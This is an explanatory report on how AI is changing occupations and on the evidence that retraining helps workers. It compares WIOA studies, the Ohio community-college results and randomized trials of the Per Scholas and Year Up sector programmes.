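# Lifelong learning, certificates and interdisciplinary training as responses to occupational change from AI

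## How AI changes occupations and how the effects of training are measured

Occupational change from AI is the shift in what people do at work and whom employers hire as software takes over or speeds up workers' tasks. The usual public response is training. Governments fund retraining and give adults credits to spend on courses, companies teach their staff to use AI tools, online platforms sell certificates, and universities offer degrees that combine machine learning with another field. It is hard to measure whether this training helps workers, because people who sign up differ from people who do not, and they often sign up at a low point in their working lives.

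### Tasks, occupations and exposure

An occupation consists of many tasks, and AI can do some of them sooner than others. A customer service representative, for example, answers routine questions, updates records, calms angry callers and decides when to make an exception to a rule. If software answers the routine questions, the job still exists, but its mix of tasks changes and fewer people may do it. Researchers therefore measure an occupation's *AI exposure*, which is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them yet.

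A standard measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which used human experts and GPT-4 to rate how closely US occupations matched the abilities of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. By those ratings, a language model alone would let workers finish about 15 percent of all US work tasks significantly faster at the same quality. Software built around the model would raise the share to between 47 and 56 percent. About 19 percent of workers held jobs in which AI might affect at least half of the tasks. The ratings are based on the AI of 2023, so they are probably too low for today's AI.

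Workers in occupations with high AI exposure scores can be affected very differently. In an *AI-augmented occupation*, people still do the work but use AI for part of it. In other exposed occupations, AI does what junior employees used to do. *Beyond the Binary*, by the Burning Glass Institute, a US labour-market research group, finds that demand is falling for skills that can be automated and rising for skills that AI augments, often within the same role. A 2025 International Labour Organization study, cited by Greathouse (2026) in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, estimated that generative AI could affect the occupations of about a quarter of the world's workers to some degree. It judged that AI would more likely transform these jobs than replace them.

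### Three aims of training

Training in response to AI can have three aims, and a course that serves one may be useless for the others.

Some training teaches people to do their present job with AI. Many workers could need it. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that more than 70 percent of US workers could come to spend over 15 percent of their time on new tasks. It also finds that employers' demand for "AI fluency" has grown elevenfold since 2022.

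Other training moves people into less exposed work, as when an office clerk retrains for a health-care job, but the obstacles are larger. Ramírez and colleagues project that roughly 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need a different job over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. Only about one in seven could make the move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certification. These projections come from a consultancy and depend heavily on how fast firms are assumed to adopt automation, but the credential requirements apply to jobs that already exist.

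The remaining aim is to bring people into AI work itself, such as building, testing and maintaining machine-learning systems. This can conflict with the aim of escaping exposure to AI, because beginners who learn to program may be entering a highly exposed occupation. Software developers are in the most exposed fifth of occupations on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, a monthly tracker of US payrolls, and employment among the youngest developers has fallen sharply.

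### The labour market in 2026

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records let researchers track monthly employment by age and occupation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. They did find a gap among young workers, with no comparable gap among experienced ones. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent a year earlier.

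Firms are adjusting mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than by laying people off. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mainly complements workers, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. However, the Stanford dashboard shows no clear relationship between the share of AI use that augments work and employment among the youngest workers.

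Young workers have lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can convey, while experienced workers have gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and mentorship. This should concern anyone who designs courses, because classroom training mostly teaches codified knowledge.

It is still unclear how much of the gap AI has caused. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was widely used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the figures as descriptive.

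Other evidence covers white-collar workers of all ages. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a workforce group that Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, helped to found, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 growth path would imply. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people employers never hired, but add that higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of it. The federal job turnover survey for September 2026 is consistent with these findings. *Economic Indicators JOLTS analysis* (Gould, 2026) noted slightly fewer layoffs and slightly more hiring, but found that new entrants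 still had a hard time.

Retraining programmes are often designed for people who have been laid off. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA), the main US law funding public job training and job-search help, has a separate stream for workers who lost their jobs. A graduate who hasn't found a first job has no lost job to show, no former employer to help pay for training, and no previous wage to restore. If AI mainly harms people in this position, a programme for laid-off workers could work well for its participants but leave most of the harm unaddressed.

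It is also unclear how far a lack of skills keeps young workers out of jobs. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) summarises a paper by Rachel Lipson, a former adviser on US industrial policy. Lipson asks policymakers to work out which of four problems they face: young workers lack skills, young workers and employers fail to find each other, there are too few entry-level jobs, or beginners cost too much for what they produce. Training addresses the lack of skills directly, and a credential may help employers find the right applicant, but neither creates vacancies, at least in the short run.

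### Skill, signal and who else can use it

Training can raise pay in two ways. It may build skill, so that the worker produces more for an employer. Or it may work through *signalling*, where an employer who cannot observe an applicant's ability directly treats the credential as evidence of it, even if the course taught nothing. The difference matters little to the person who gets the job, but it matters a lot to a government paying for a hundred thousand certificates, because a certificate that only signals ability mainly changes who gets the job and loses value once every applicant has one.

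It is difficult to separate the value of the skills students learn from the value of the credential itself. One approach compares students who finished a credential with students who started college and left without one. In his review of US training research, *Workforce Development in the US*, Holzer (2025) reports that across eight state studies certificate holders earned 5 to 8 percent more than non-completers, and holders of associate degrees, which usually take two years, earned 20 to 25 percent more. Part of that difference is the "sheepskin effect", the value of the credential itself, but completers have usually taken more classes too. Non-completers had earned about 20 credits on average, a third of an associate degree, and made roughly 8 to 10 percent more than people who never enrolled. They probably owed most of that gain to skill, since they had no credential to show employers.

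Dropouts also change what a course is worth to someone deciding whether to enrol. The expected gain is

*(chance of finishing × gain for finishers) + (chance of dropping out × gain for dropouts).*

In one Florida study that Holzer reviews, vocational certificates raised earnings by 20 to 30 percent over high school alone, but only about 40 percent of students completed the programmes. If dropouts gained nothing, enrolling would raise earnings by 8 to 12 percent on average. A prospectus that gives the figure for graduates overstates what an applicant can expect to gain.

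Economists also distinguish training by which employers can use the skills it teaches. *General training* teaches skills that are worth as much to other employers as to the one paying for it, such as how to check the output of a widely sold AI model. *Firm-specific training* teaches skills that are useful only at the current employer, such as how to work with its in-house claims system. Firms have more reason to pay for firm-specific training, because a rival can't benefit from it by hiring the worker away, but many also pay for some general training.

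### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Trainees' pay before and after a course is the easiest figure for a training provider to produce, but it is close to worthless as evidence of the course's effect. People choose whether to enrol, and they tend to do so when things have gone wrong. In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter documented that trainees' earnings fall shortly before they enrol, a pattern now known as "Ashenfelter's dip". A before-and-after comparison attributes all of the later rise in earnings to the course, although some of it may be a return to the path that a temporary setback had interrupted, as Hull, Kolesár and Walters (2022) explain in *Labour by Design*.

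Comparing trainees with the general population tends to understate the benefits of training. Trainees usually have less schooling and lower past earnings than other people, so a useful programme can look harmful. Two people with the same past earnings may still not be comparable. People often use training as a form of job search. In *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, Heckman and Smith found that changes in labour force status, such as from work to unemployment, predict enrolment better than changes in earnings do.

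An invented example shows the size of the errors. Two hundred office clerks apply for a course with 100 places. They used to earn $40,000 a year, but after losing jobs or hours they averaged $28,000 in the year before applying. A lottery decides who gets an offer. Of the 100 winners, 60 attend and 40 do not, and none of the losers finds a similar course elsewhere. Two years later, the losers average $37,000 a year. The winners average $38,800, with those who attended averaging $41,000 and those who did not averaging $35,500.

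| Comparison | Calculation | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Attenders, before and after | $41,000 − $28,000 | $13,000 |
| Attenders against no-shows | $41,000 − $35,500 | $5,500 |
| All winners against all losers (effect of the offer) | $38,800 − $37,000 | $1,800 |
| Effect on those who attended | $1,800 ÷ 0.60 | $3,000 |
| Attenders against matched clerks who never applied | $41,000 − $37,200 | $3,800 |

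The provider could truthfully say that its trainees' pay rose by 46 percent, but pay also rose by $9,000 among applicants who did not get a place and took no course. Comparing people who attended with those who did not show up removes the recovery in pay that would have happened without training. However, it introduces a different error, because people who attend are likely to be more determined, healthier or less burdened at home.

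The lottery avoids both problems. Chance alone decides who wins, so winners and losers start out alike on average. The $1,800 difference between them is the *effect of the offer*, which is the average difference between everyone offered training, including those who never attend, and everyone not offered it. An agency needs this number to decide whether to fund more places, but a clerk deciding whether to go needs the effect of attending. If the offer did nothing for the 40 who stayed away, the whole difference came from the 60 who went, and dividing $1,800 by 0.60 gives an average effect of $3,000 for each person who attended.

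That division needs care when lottery losers can train elsewhere. Suppose 20 of them had found an equally good course. Their group's average would rise to $37,600, and the effect of the offer would shrink to $1,200, although the course was as good as before. Dividing by 0.40, the difference in attendance between the groups, still gives $3,000, but strictly this figure applies only to people who trained because they won the lottery.

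Often there is no lottery, so researchers use a *matched comparison*, which compares trainees with similar people who did not train. In this example, those are clerks of the same age and region whose pay had also dropped to $28,000. The resulting estimate is $3,800, which is much better than $13,000 but still too high, because payroll records do not show how determined people are and so the clerks cannot be matched on it.

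Researchers have checked matching against a real experiment. The National Supported Work programme of the 1970s gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of supervised training and assigned places at random. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) re-examines the most commonly used sample of its male participants, for whom the experiment shows a gain of $1,794 in 1978 earnings. When men from a large national survey replace the randomly chosen control group, without adjustment, the programme appears to reduce earnings by $8,497. With a different survey, the apparent loss is $15,204. Men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 respectively in 1975, compared with about $1,500 for the trainees.

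Matching on background and past earnings brought the estimate from the first survey close to the experimental result. With the second survey, the various adjustment methods gave estimates from $4 to $2,420. Imbens and Xu then ran placebo tests, applying the same methods to earnings from before the programme, when the true effect must be zero. The methods generally failed these tests, which suggests that the close estimate from the first survey was partly luck.

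According to Holzer, non-randomized studies can come close to the results of some randomized trials if they match people within the same local labour market on at least eight quarters of work history before enrolment. This works better for a 45-year-old clerk with a long payroll record than for a 23-year-old whose only earnings come from summer jobs. Randomized trials are therefore much harder to replace for the younger age group, in which the employment gap has opened.

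## US federal retraining and workers from AI-exposed occupations

The largest body of evidence on whether retraining helps people leave AI-exposed work comes from the records of the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). Two research teams have analysed these records. One found that workers from exposed occupations who trained later earned over 10% more than similar people who did not. The other found that WIOA rarely moved people into work that is harder to automate. The findings differ mostly because the teams counted different people and defined success differently.

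### What WIOA offers, and to how many

People enter WIOA through American Job Centers, local offices for job seekers. Most receive only help with their job search, such as career counselling and job matching, from an employment service dating from the Wagner-Peyser Act of 1933. A smaller number receive occupational training that the government pays for in full, often through a voucher for an approved course. Two programmes provide most of this training. The Adult programme gives priority to people who have low incomes, receive public assistance or face other barriers to work. The Dislocated Worker programme serves people who have been laid off or given notice.

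Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, compiled records of about 23 million completed periods of participation in Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) programmes from 2017 to 2023. Participants received formal training in about 5 percent of these periods, and the share did not exceed 6.1 percent in any year. This share understates WIOA's role in training, because about 19 million of the records are for people who used only the employment service. In the Adult and Dislocated Worker streams, roughly 200,000 of 500,000 participants a year receive training vouchers. The vouchers cost about $500 million a year, compared with $25 billion for Pell Grants, the main federal grants for college students, so the budget alone limits how many workers WIOA could retrain if AI displaced them quickly.

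The trainees in these records had most often worked as customer service representatives, cashiers and labourers. After training, 16 percent drove heavy trucks, by far the most common job, followed by registered nursing, practical nursing and medical assisting. The WIOA records therefore mostly show whether training can move people out of exposed work, and provide little evidence about courses that teach people to use or build AI.

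### Trainees compared with people who only got job-search help

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, asked how much training raised the pay of people from AI-exposed occupations. Their August 2025 version, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, starts from 1.67 million periods of training that ended between 2012 and 2023. The records can show a trainee's occupation before training, the occupation the course aimed at and the occupation afterwards. They also include earnings for three quarters before entry and three quarters after exit.

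Hyman and colleagues' main measure of AI exposure dates from 2017. Seven raters used 23 questions, scored from 1 to 5, to judge how suitable each task in an occupation was for machine learning. The team averaged these ratings by occupation and split the occupations at the median. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were the most common trainees in the top fifth of exposure, and hand labourers, forklift drivers and packers were the most common in the bottom fifth. The scores have an average of 3.47 and a standard deviation of only 0.10, so two occupations on either side of the median may differ very little, but moving the dividing line did not change the overall pattern. A second measure, from *GPTs are GPTs*, covers language models.

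The 2017 measure correlates strongly with the kind of routine mental work done in offices, so in the early years of the data, "highly exposed" workers were mainly exposed to ordinary software.

States and local boards differ in whether they report occupation codes, and only 22 percent of training periods had complete codes. The team also required earnings in all six quarters and full background information, which left 108,215 matched periods, or about one in fifteen of those it started with. People with missing codes were similar in age, schooling and past earnings to those with complete codes. But Jacobs and Canedy, writing about the same records, suggest that the local agencies that report occupations carefully may also run better programmes, and this comparison cannot rule that out.

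Hyman and colleagues paired each trainee with someone who had received job-search help but no training. Both had left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of AI exposure. Among people who met those conditions, the team chose the closest match on sex, age, race, schooling, benefit receipt, location and several other characteristics. Although the team did not match on past earnings, trainees and their matches had earned nearly the same amounts beforehand, with average differences below $100 a quarter. A dip in pay before training therefore affected both groups about equally.

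The table gives the pooled results in 2010 dollars. The percentages divide each gain by the trainees' own earlier earnings.

| Trainees | Quarterly earnings before | Quarterly gain over matches | Gain as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From more exposed occupations | $10,949 | $1,466 | 13% |
| From less exposed occupations | $9,680 | $1,945 | 20% |
| Training for more exposed occupations | $11,530 | $1,039 | 9% |
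| Training for less exposed occupations | $9,340 | $2,272 | 24% |

Workers from exposed occupations gained about $1,470 a quarter, 25 percent less than workers from less exposed ones. The paper also reports a 29 percent penalty for people who trained for "AI-intensive" occupations. This figure compares their gain of $1,039 with the $1,466 average for everyone who came from an exposed occupation, but the two groups overlap because many people left one exposed job and trained for another. The bottom two rows of the table compare separate groups and show a gap of 54 percent.

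Neither figure measures the effect of choosing one course over another, because people who train as nurses may differ in many ways from people who train as claims clerks, and a nursing licence can raise pay for reasons unrelated to AI. "AI-intensive" here means exposed to AI. The category includes claims clerks who never use an AI tool, so the penalty is not evidence against learning to use AI.

The sample also excludes graduates looking for a first job, who are among the people policymakers worry about most, because everyone in it had earnings both before and after the programme. The average trainee from an exposed occupation was 40. These workers did not necessarily lose their jobs because of AI. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025), co-author Karen Ni said that the cause could be anything, such as the closure of a regional office. The trainees had earned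 about $40,000 a year on average, and Ni warned against applying the results to everyone.

### What the revised version changed

Hyman and colleagues' revised paper extends the data to 2024 and covers 1.9 million periods of training. According to its abstract, workers from exposed occupations gained about $900 a quarter from training before 2020 and $2,900 a quarter in 2022–2024. The earlier version gave a single average of $1,470, which combined years of small gains with years of much larger ones.

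The team also changed its explanation of the gains. In August 2025 it found that the gains in all groups came mostly from the latest years, when employers were short of staff. It suggested that a training credential is a stronger signal when firms have to hire people they would normally pass over. In the revised version, workers from less exposed occupations had large gains throughout, and the steep rise was among workers from exposed occupations. The team now attributes that rise mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations, and partly to the growth of programmes that teach skills complementary to AI.

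If staff shortages produced the gains, the gains should shrink when hiring slows, but if moves to better occupations produced them, they could last, at least while those occupations keep hiring. In the August version, the share of trainees moving into *more* exposed occupations had stayed fairly stable over the years, while the pay gains of those who made that move had grown. This fits the newer explanation less easily, so the shortage explanation still deserves some weight.

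### How the AI Retrainability Index works

Hyman and colleagues also rank occupations by how well their workers retrain for more exposed work. In the August version, the AI Retrainability Index starts with the change in AI exposure between a trainee's old and new jobs, and subtracts the same change for the matched person who did not train. It then takes the trainee's pay gain relative to the match and rescales it so that the worst result in the data becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. The two numbers are multiplied:

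*(trainee's change in exposure − match's change in exposure) × rescaled pay gain.*

An occupation's score combines the results for all the jobs its workers moved into. A high score means that they moved into more exposed jobs and earned more by doing so. Only three of 23 broad occupational groups had positive scores: legal work, computing and mathematics, and arts, design and media. Paralegals, who dominate the legal group, often became insurance claims clerks. The score treats this as a success, even though Hyman and colleagues describe the claims clerk's job as one that machines could presumably do.

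When trainees move to jobs less exposed than their matches' jobs, the formula gives a lower score for a larger pay gain. For example, if trainees from two occupations both move to jobs half a standard deviation less exposed, a rescaled pay gain of 0.3 produces a score of −0.15, while a gain of 0.9 produces −0.45. A low rank therefore does not mean that retraining failed. Health support occupations rank 20th, although nursing assistants, the largest occupation in that group, often raised their pay by becoming registered nurses. Office and administrative support ranks 22nd, and many of its customer service representatives went into truck driving and moving work.

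The paper uses a simpler test to estimate that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable." An occupation passes if its average trainee does at least as well as the match on both pay and exposure, so trainees need not have moved to more exposed work. Among highly exposed occupations, only 21 to 23 percent pass.

### A second index, based on routine work

In Jacobs and Canedy's Retrainability Index, moving away from automatable work raises the score, which is close to the opposite of how the similarly named measure works. They measure how automatable an occupation is by its *routine task intensity*, the extent to which it consists of repetitive, rule-following tasks. They argue that the automation workers faced between 2017 and 2023 was computerisation rather than AI.

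Their index gives half its weight to pay and a quarter each to routine mental and routine manual work:

*index = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine mental work − 0.25 × change in routine manual work.*

All three parts are first converted to a common scale. The conversion for pay is roughly logarithmic, so equal percentage raises count equally. Scores can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no change.

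In a hypothetical example, a customer service representative trains as a truck driver, and her pay rises from $8,000 to $10,000 a quarter. It is assumed that average pay in the data runs from $100 to $30,000 a quarter and that her two jobs have the routine scores shown here.

| Part of the index | Before | After | Change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, rescaled | 0.768 | 0.807 | +0.039 | +0.020 |
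| Routine mental work | 0.65 | 0.45 | −0.20 | +0.050 |
| Routine manual work | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 | −0.100 |
| **Index** | | | | **−0.030** |

She earns 25 percent more and has left one of the most exposed occupations, but her score is negative. If she had returned to her old occupation with the same raise, she would have scored +0.020 and counted as a success. Her move to trucking would also lower her old occupation's score on Hyman and colleagues' index, because trucking is less exposed. Her pay and her prospects in trucking are better measures of whether she is better off, but neither index reports them separately.

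Jacobs and Canedy found a median score of 0.01 in the actual data. About 27 percent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Of those who received formal training, 76 percent had higher real earnings afterwards, but only 39 percent moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks and 29 percent to work with fewer routine manual tasks. Jacobs and Canedy conclude that WIOA works mainly as a "second chance" programme that helps vulnerable people return to a basic wage but does not make them much safer from automation.

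The paper's tables show that the average trainee ended up in a slightly more routine job, which is unsurprising given how many became truck drivers. The text describes the average changes in routine work among trainees, +0.02 for mental tasks and +0.06 for manual ones, as subdued improvements. But the index formula subtracts these changes, and the published index values come out right only if a positive number means more routine work.

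Missing occupation codes limit this study even more than the other one. Jacobs and Canedy could calculate the occupation-based index for only about 1 percent of their records. They also built an industry-based version that covers almost half, but changes in an industry's routine score explain only 1 to 3 percent of the variation in workers' own occupational scores, because one industry can include very different occupations, such as surgeons and filing clerks in a hospital.

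Apprenticeships did best among the larger types of training. About 71 percent of registered apprentices had a positive score, compared with 58 percent of people who received no training. Their advantage came from pay, as their work became neither more nor less routine on average. Jacobs and Canedy also matched apprentices with similar participants, and the apprentices still scored 0.038 higher. But apprentices were younger and more often employed when they entered, and matching did not remove all such differences.

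### Why the two papers sound opposed

The figures on people returning to their old occupation and industry cover all WIOA participants, most of whom received no training. A cashier who gets help with a résumé and finds another cashier's job counts toward the 27 percent, but her case is not evidence that training fails to help people change occupations. Hyman and colleagues studied only trainees and found that only a small share stayed in the same detailed occupation.

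Truck driving involves little AI exposure but may involve a lot of routine manual work, so moving into it helps explain high returns in one paper but can lower the score in the other.

The comparison groups differ too. Most of Jacobs and Canedy's figures compare participants with their own past, while Hyman and colleagues compare trainees with similar people who did not train. When Jacobs and Canedy did match trainees with non-trainees, they found a very small negative effect on their index, −0.009. This result and the $1,470 gain can both be true, because a small shift towards routine manual work can cancel out the effect of a sizeable raise on the index. On the pay scale assumed in the invented example, a 13 percent raise adds only about 0.011 to the index. The average change in routine manual work was 0.05 higher for trainees than for other participants, which subtracts about 0.012.

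This reconciles the numbers but doesn't show that training raised pay. Part of the trainees' gain may be *mean reversion*, the recovery from a low point that inflates before-and-after comparisons. Before they entered, Jacobs and Canedy's trainees had earned about half as much as other participants, a gap of roughly $2,600 a quarter in 2023. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge that much of the pay growth among the 76 percent could have happened without training.

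Mean reversion is a weaker objection to the matched estimate, because the comparison group had equally low earnings and an equal chance to recover. Self-selection remains a problem because participants and their caseworkers decide who trains. About 30 percent of trainees from exposed occupations were working when they entered, compared with 20 percent of their matches. A 13 percent gain is also large for federal retraining, where randomized trials have generally found little or no average effect. Some of the gain is probably due to selection, though it is not possible to tell how much from the data.

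### Unemployed workers who went back to college in Ohio

Both WIOA papers follow people for a year or less after they leave the programme, which is too short to tell whether a new career pays off. *Further Education During Unemployment* (Leung and Pei, 2023) uses a longer record from Ohio. It studies workers who claimed unemployment insurance between 2004 and 2011 and then enrolled at a public community college or technical centre within two years. Nearly 88,000 laid-off workers enrolled at these colleges and centres, compared with 27,000 who retrained through WIOA's predecessor.

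About 4 percent of claims led to enrolment. Those who enrolled started almost a year after their layoff on average and studied for four or five terms, mostly in occupational courses. Within four years, 26 percent had earned a credential, so the results mostly reflect people who took classes without completing a certificate or degree.

Leung and Pei matched each student with a worker of the same sex who had lost a job in the same quarter and did not enroll. They also matched on whether the lost job was in manufacturing, on earnings in the three years before the layoff, and on earnings in every quarter between layoff and enrollment. When they left out earnings after the layoff, the estimated effect changed from a gain of $348 a quarter to a loss of $219. Shortening the earlier earnings history made little difference as long as they kept the most recent quarters.

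This is somewhat reassuring about the WIOA estimate. It uses past earnings from only three quarters, well short of the eight that Holzer recommends, but they are the quarters just before entry. However, Hyman and colleagues checked only that earnings were equal on average, so individual pairs could still be poorly matched.

For about two years after enrolling, the Ohio students earned less than their matches because they were studying instead of working or looking for work. In the third and fourth years they earned $348 a quarter more, or about 6 percent. Leung and Pei treat this as a cautious estimate, and their upper estimate is 9 percent. The 6 percent figure compares students only with people who never enrolled. This slightly understates the gain, because workers who enrolled late had been earning less than similar people who never enrolled.

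The gain came mostly from working more weeks. Students worked an average of 7.9 weeks a quarter, compared with 7.3 for their matches, at nearly the same weekly pay. The gain was also concentrated among people who changed industry, particularly those who moved into health care. Even so, neither group had returned to its average pre-layoff earnings after four years.

The earnings gain grew to 13 percent for an early group that Leung and Pei could follow for ten years. Researchers who stopped measuring earnings after two years would have concluded that going back to college lowered them.

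The WIOA papers omit the early losses for a different reason. They measure earnings only after people leave the programme, so they exclude what trainees gave up while enrolled. Trainees from exposed occupations stayed about two quarters longer than their matches. If they had earned nothing in that time and would otherwise have earned their former pay, gains of $1,466 would take about three and a half years to make up the loss. Many trainees work part-time or would have been unemployed anyway, so the actual loss is smaller, but three quarters of data after exit are too few to show whether the gains last long enough to cover it.

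In Ohio, students aged 40 and over gained about as much from training as younger students did, when each group was compared with workers of similar age. In Jacobs and Canedy's records, the share of participants with a positive score falls from 65 percent in their early twenties to 47 percent in their early sixties. Most of those participants did not train, so the decline does not show that training older workers is a waste. Older workers recover less well from losing a job whether or not they train, and that alone is no reason to refuse them training.

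In Ohio, former manufacturing workers earned only 2 percent more than their matches in the third and fourth years, while other workers earned 9 percent more. The former manufacturing workers were more likely to change industry and give up skills specific to their old one, so their gains may have taken longer to appear.

Labour market conditions mattered at least as much. People laid off in 2010 and early 2011 gained 8 to 12 percent, while those laid off in 2006 and 2007 gained nothing measurable. Differences in who enrolled explained little of the gap. The later group studied while jobs were scarce and finished during the recovery, whereas the earlier group finished as the Great Recession began.

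Hyman and colleagues present their WIOA findings as evidence against an older view, based on more than 200 evaluations, that training works better when unemployment is high. But the effect may depend on whether unemployment is high when trainees enter or when they finish. Trainees from exposed occupations spent about five quarters in WIOA on average. Someone who left in early 2022 had typically entered in late 2020, when unemployment was high and workers gave up little by training instead of working, and finished when employers were struggling to find staff. That timing may explain much of the high returns of 2022–2024, and a worker who finishes the same course when employers are hiring few people should expect lower returns.

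## Training for one industry: Per Scholas, Year Up and attempts to copy them

In Ohio and in the WIOA records, the return to training depended heavily on where people worked afterwards and whether employers were hiring when they finished. *Sector programmes* try to address both by designing training with employers in one high-demand industry and placing people directly into jobs there. A few have produced some of the largest earnings gains in any randomized trial of US job training, but several attempts to copy them have produced no gain.

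### What an average training place buys

*An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining* (August 2026), by independent researcher David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, which published it, combines 56 randomized US studies. Offering someone a place in a retraining program costs about $13,000, raises their chance of having a job by two to three percentage points and adds about $1,000 to their yearly pay. Work Shift, a news site on education and work, cites slightly lower averages from the full report, about two points and $800 a year. The employment gain also seems to fade, from 2.8 points in the second year to 1.7 points in years three to five, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), a machine-written summary of the review.

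At $1,000 a year, the extra earnings take 13 years to match the cost. If future earnings are discounted by 3 percent a year, they take about 17 years, or about 23 if the extra earnings are $800 a year. An average programme therefore pays off only if its effects last well beyond the few years most trials cover.

The government recovers more than half of what it spends, through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly break even overall. These findings imply that trainees keep only about half of their extra earnings. For example, if a programme costs $13,000 per trainee, raises the trainee's earnings by the same amount and returns $7,000 to the government, the government's net cost is $6,000. The trainee also ends up $6,000 better off, keeping about $460 of each extra $1,000.

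The training is usually free, but the average course takes six months. Someone who gave up $3,000 in take-home pay to attend would need six or seven years to earn it back at that rate. Someone who would have been out of work anyway gives up much less by attending.

The employment figures look worse. A hundred training places cost $1.3 million and lead to two or three more people having jobs. According to Work Shift, Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that effects of this size "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate." Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs, but a company trying to reassure them would be unlikely to choose this conclusion.

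The studies mostly followed young or low-income job seekers who trained for work such as nursing assistance, IT support or welding. They did not cover apprenticeships or community colleges. The average is a poor forecast for a laid-off accountant, who has far more pay to recover and may need years of retraining.

A few sector programmes raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. Two of the best known, Per Scholas and Year Up, train people for entry-level office and technology jobs.

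### From application to first job

Per Scholas trains people for IT jobs. When researchers studied it in New York City in the early 2010s, applicants needed a high-school diploma or its equivalent. They also had to attend interviews and information sessions before enrolling, which probably discouraged less motivated applicants. The Stochastic Parrot reports that Per Scholas accepts about one in five applicants.

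Those who got in took 15 weeks of technical training, along with sessions on how to find and keep a job. The course prepared them for an industry certification that many employers in the field recognise. Staff then looked for suitable vacancies and recommended trainees to employers. They stayed in touch with both after the trainee started work, so they could help if a problem with a supervisor or childcare threatened the job.

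Year Up lasts a year and serves people aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school but are neither studying nor working full-time. It also selects applicants for motivation. For the first six months, participants learn technical subjects such as IT and financial operations, and practise writing, giving presentations and business etiquette. They then spend six months as full-time interns in entry-level positions, often at large companies.

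Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that reviews evidence on social programmes, puts the typical stipend at $150 a week during training and $220 during the internship. The stipends total about $9,600 over the year and help people stay in the programme if they could not otherwise go that long without a wage. The programme costs about $28,290 per participant, of which employers pay $16,700 in fees for their interns.

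### What the trials found

In the main trials of these programmes, researchers randomly assigned places among applicants who had passed the screening. The results measure the effect of being offered a place.

The WorkAdvance trial tested one model of sector training at four organisations. It enrolled about 2,560 people between June 2011 and June 2013, mostly Black or Hispanic adults on low incomes. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2020) uses state earnings records to compare the sites. Two of the researchers work at MDRC, the organisation that ran the original evaluation. The table gives average yearly earnings in the second and third years after random assignment.

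| Organisation and industry | People in trial | Control group's earnings | Effect of the offer | Rise in share working in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York: IT | 690 | $15,769 | +$4,877 (31%) | 42 points |
| Towards Employment, Ohio: health care, manufacturing | 698 | $12,309 | +$1,532 (12%) | 18 points |
| Madison Strategies, Tulsa: transport, manufacturing | 697 | $15,167 | +$870 (6%) | 23 points |
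| St. Nick's Alliance, New York: environmental clean-up | 479 | $15,659 | −$90 (−1%) | 11 points |
| All four | 2,564 | $14,636 | +$1,965 (13%) | 24 points |

Only the gain at Per Scholas and the average gain across all four sites were statistically significant. Per Scholas had about a quarter of the participants but accounted for two-thirds of the total gain. Gains at the other three sites averaged about $870 a year, which is no better than ordinary job training.

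In an earlier trial, people who entered Per Scholas around 2004, when it mainly taught computer repair and refurbishment, earned 35 percent more than the control group in the second year. In WorkAdvance, Per Scholas's services cost $4,459 more per person than those the control group used, and the earnings gains added up to $28,661 over five years. Across all four WorkAdvance sites, participants still earned about 12 percent more than the control group in the sixth year.

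The main Year Up trial followed 2,544 young adults in eight urban areas. In the seventh year after random assignment, those offered a place earned $8,251 (30 percent) more than the control group, according to Arnold Ventures. The gain was about 40 percent in the third year, but it may not have been larger in dollars, because the control group's pay probably rose as its members got older. At the seventh-year rate, the extra earnings would add up to the programme's full cost in less than three and a half years, and to the part employers do not pay in about a year and a half.

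A much smaller Year Up trial offered places to 102 people and refused 41. Those refused could reapply after ten months, and about 30 percent of them took part in Year Up during the second and third years. The gain appeared to fall from 64 percent in the second year to 12 percent in the fourth, but by then the comparison was partly between two groups of Year Up participants.

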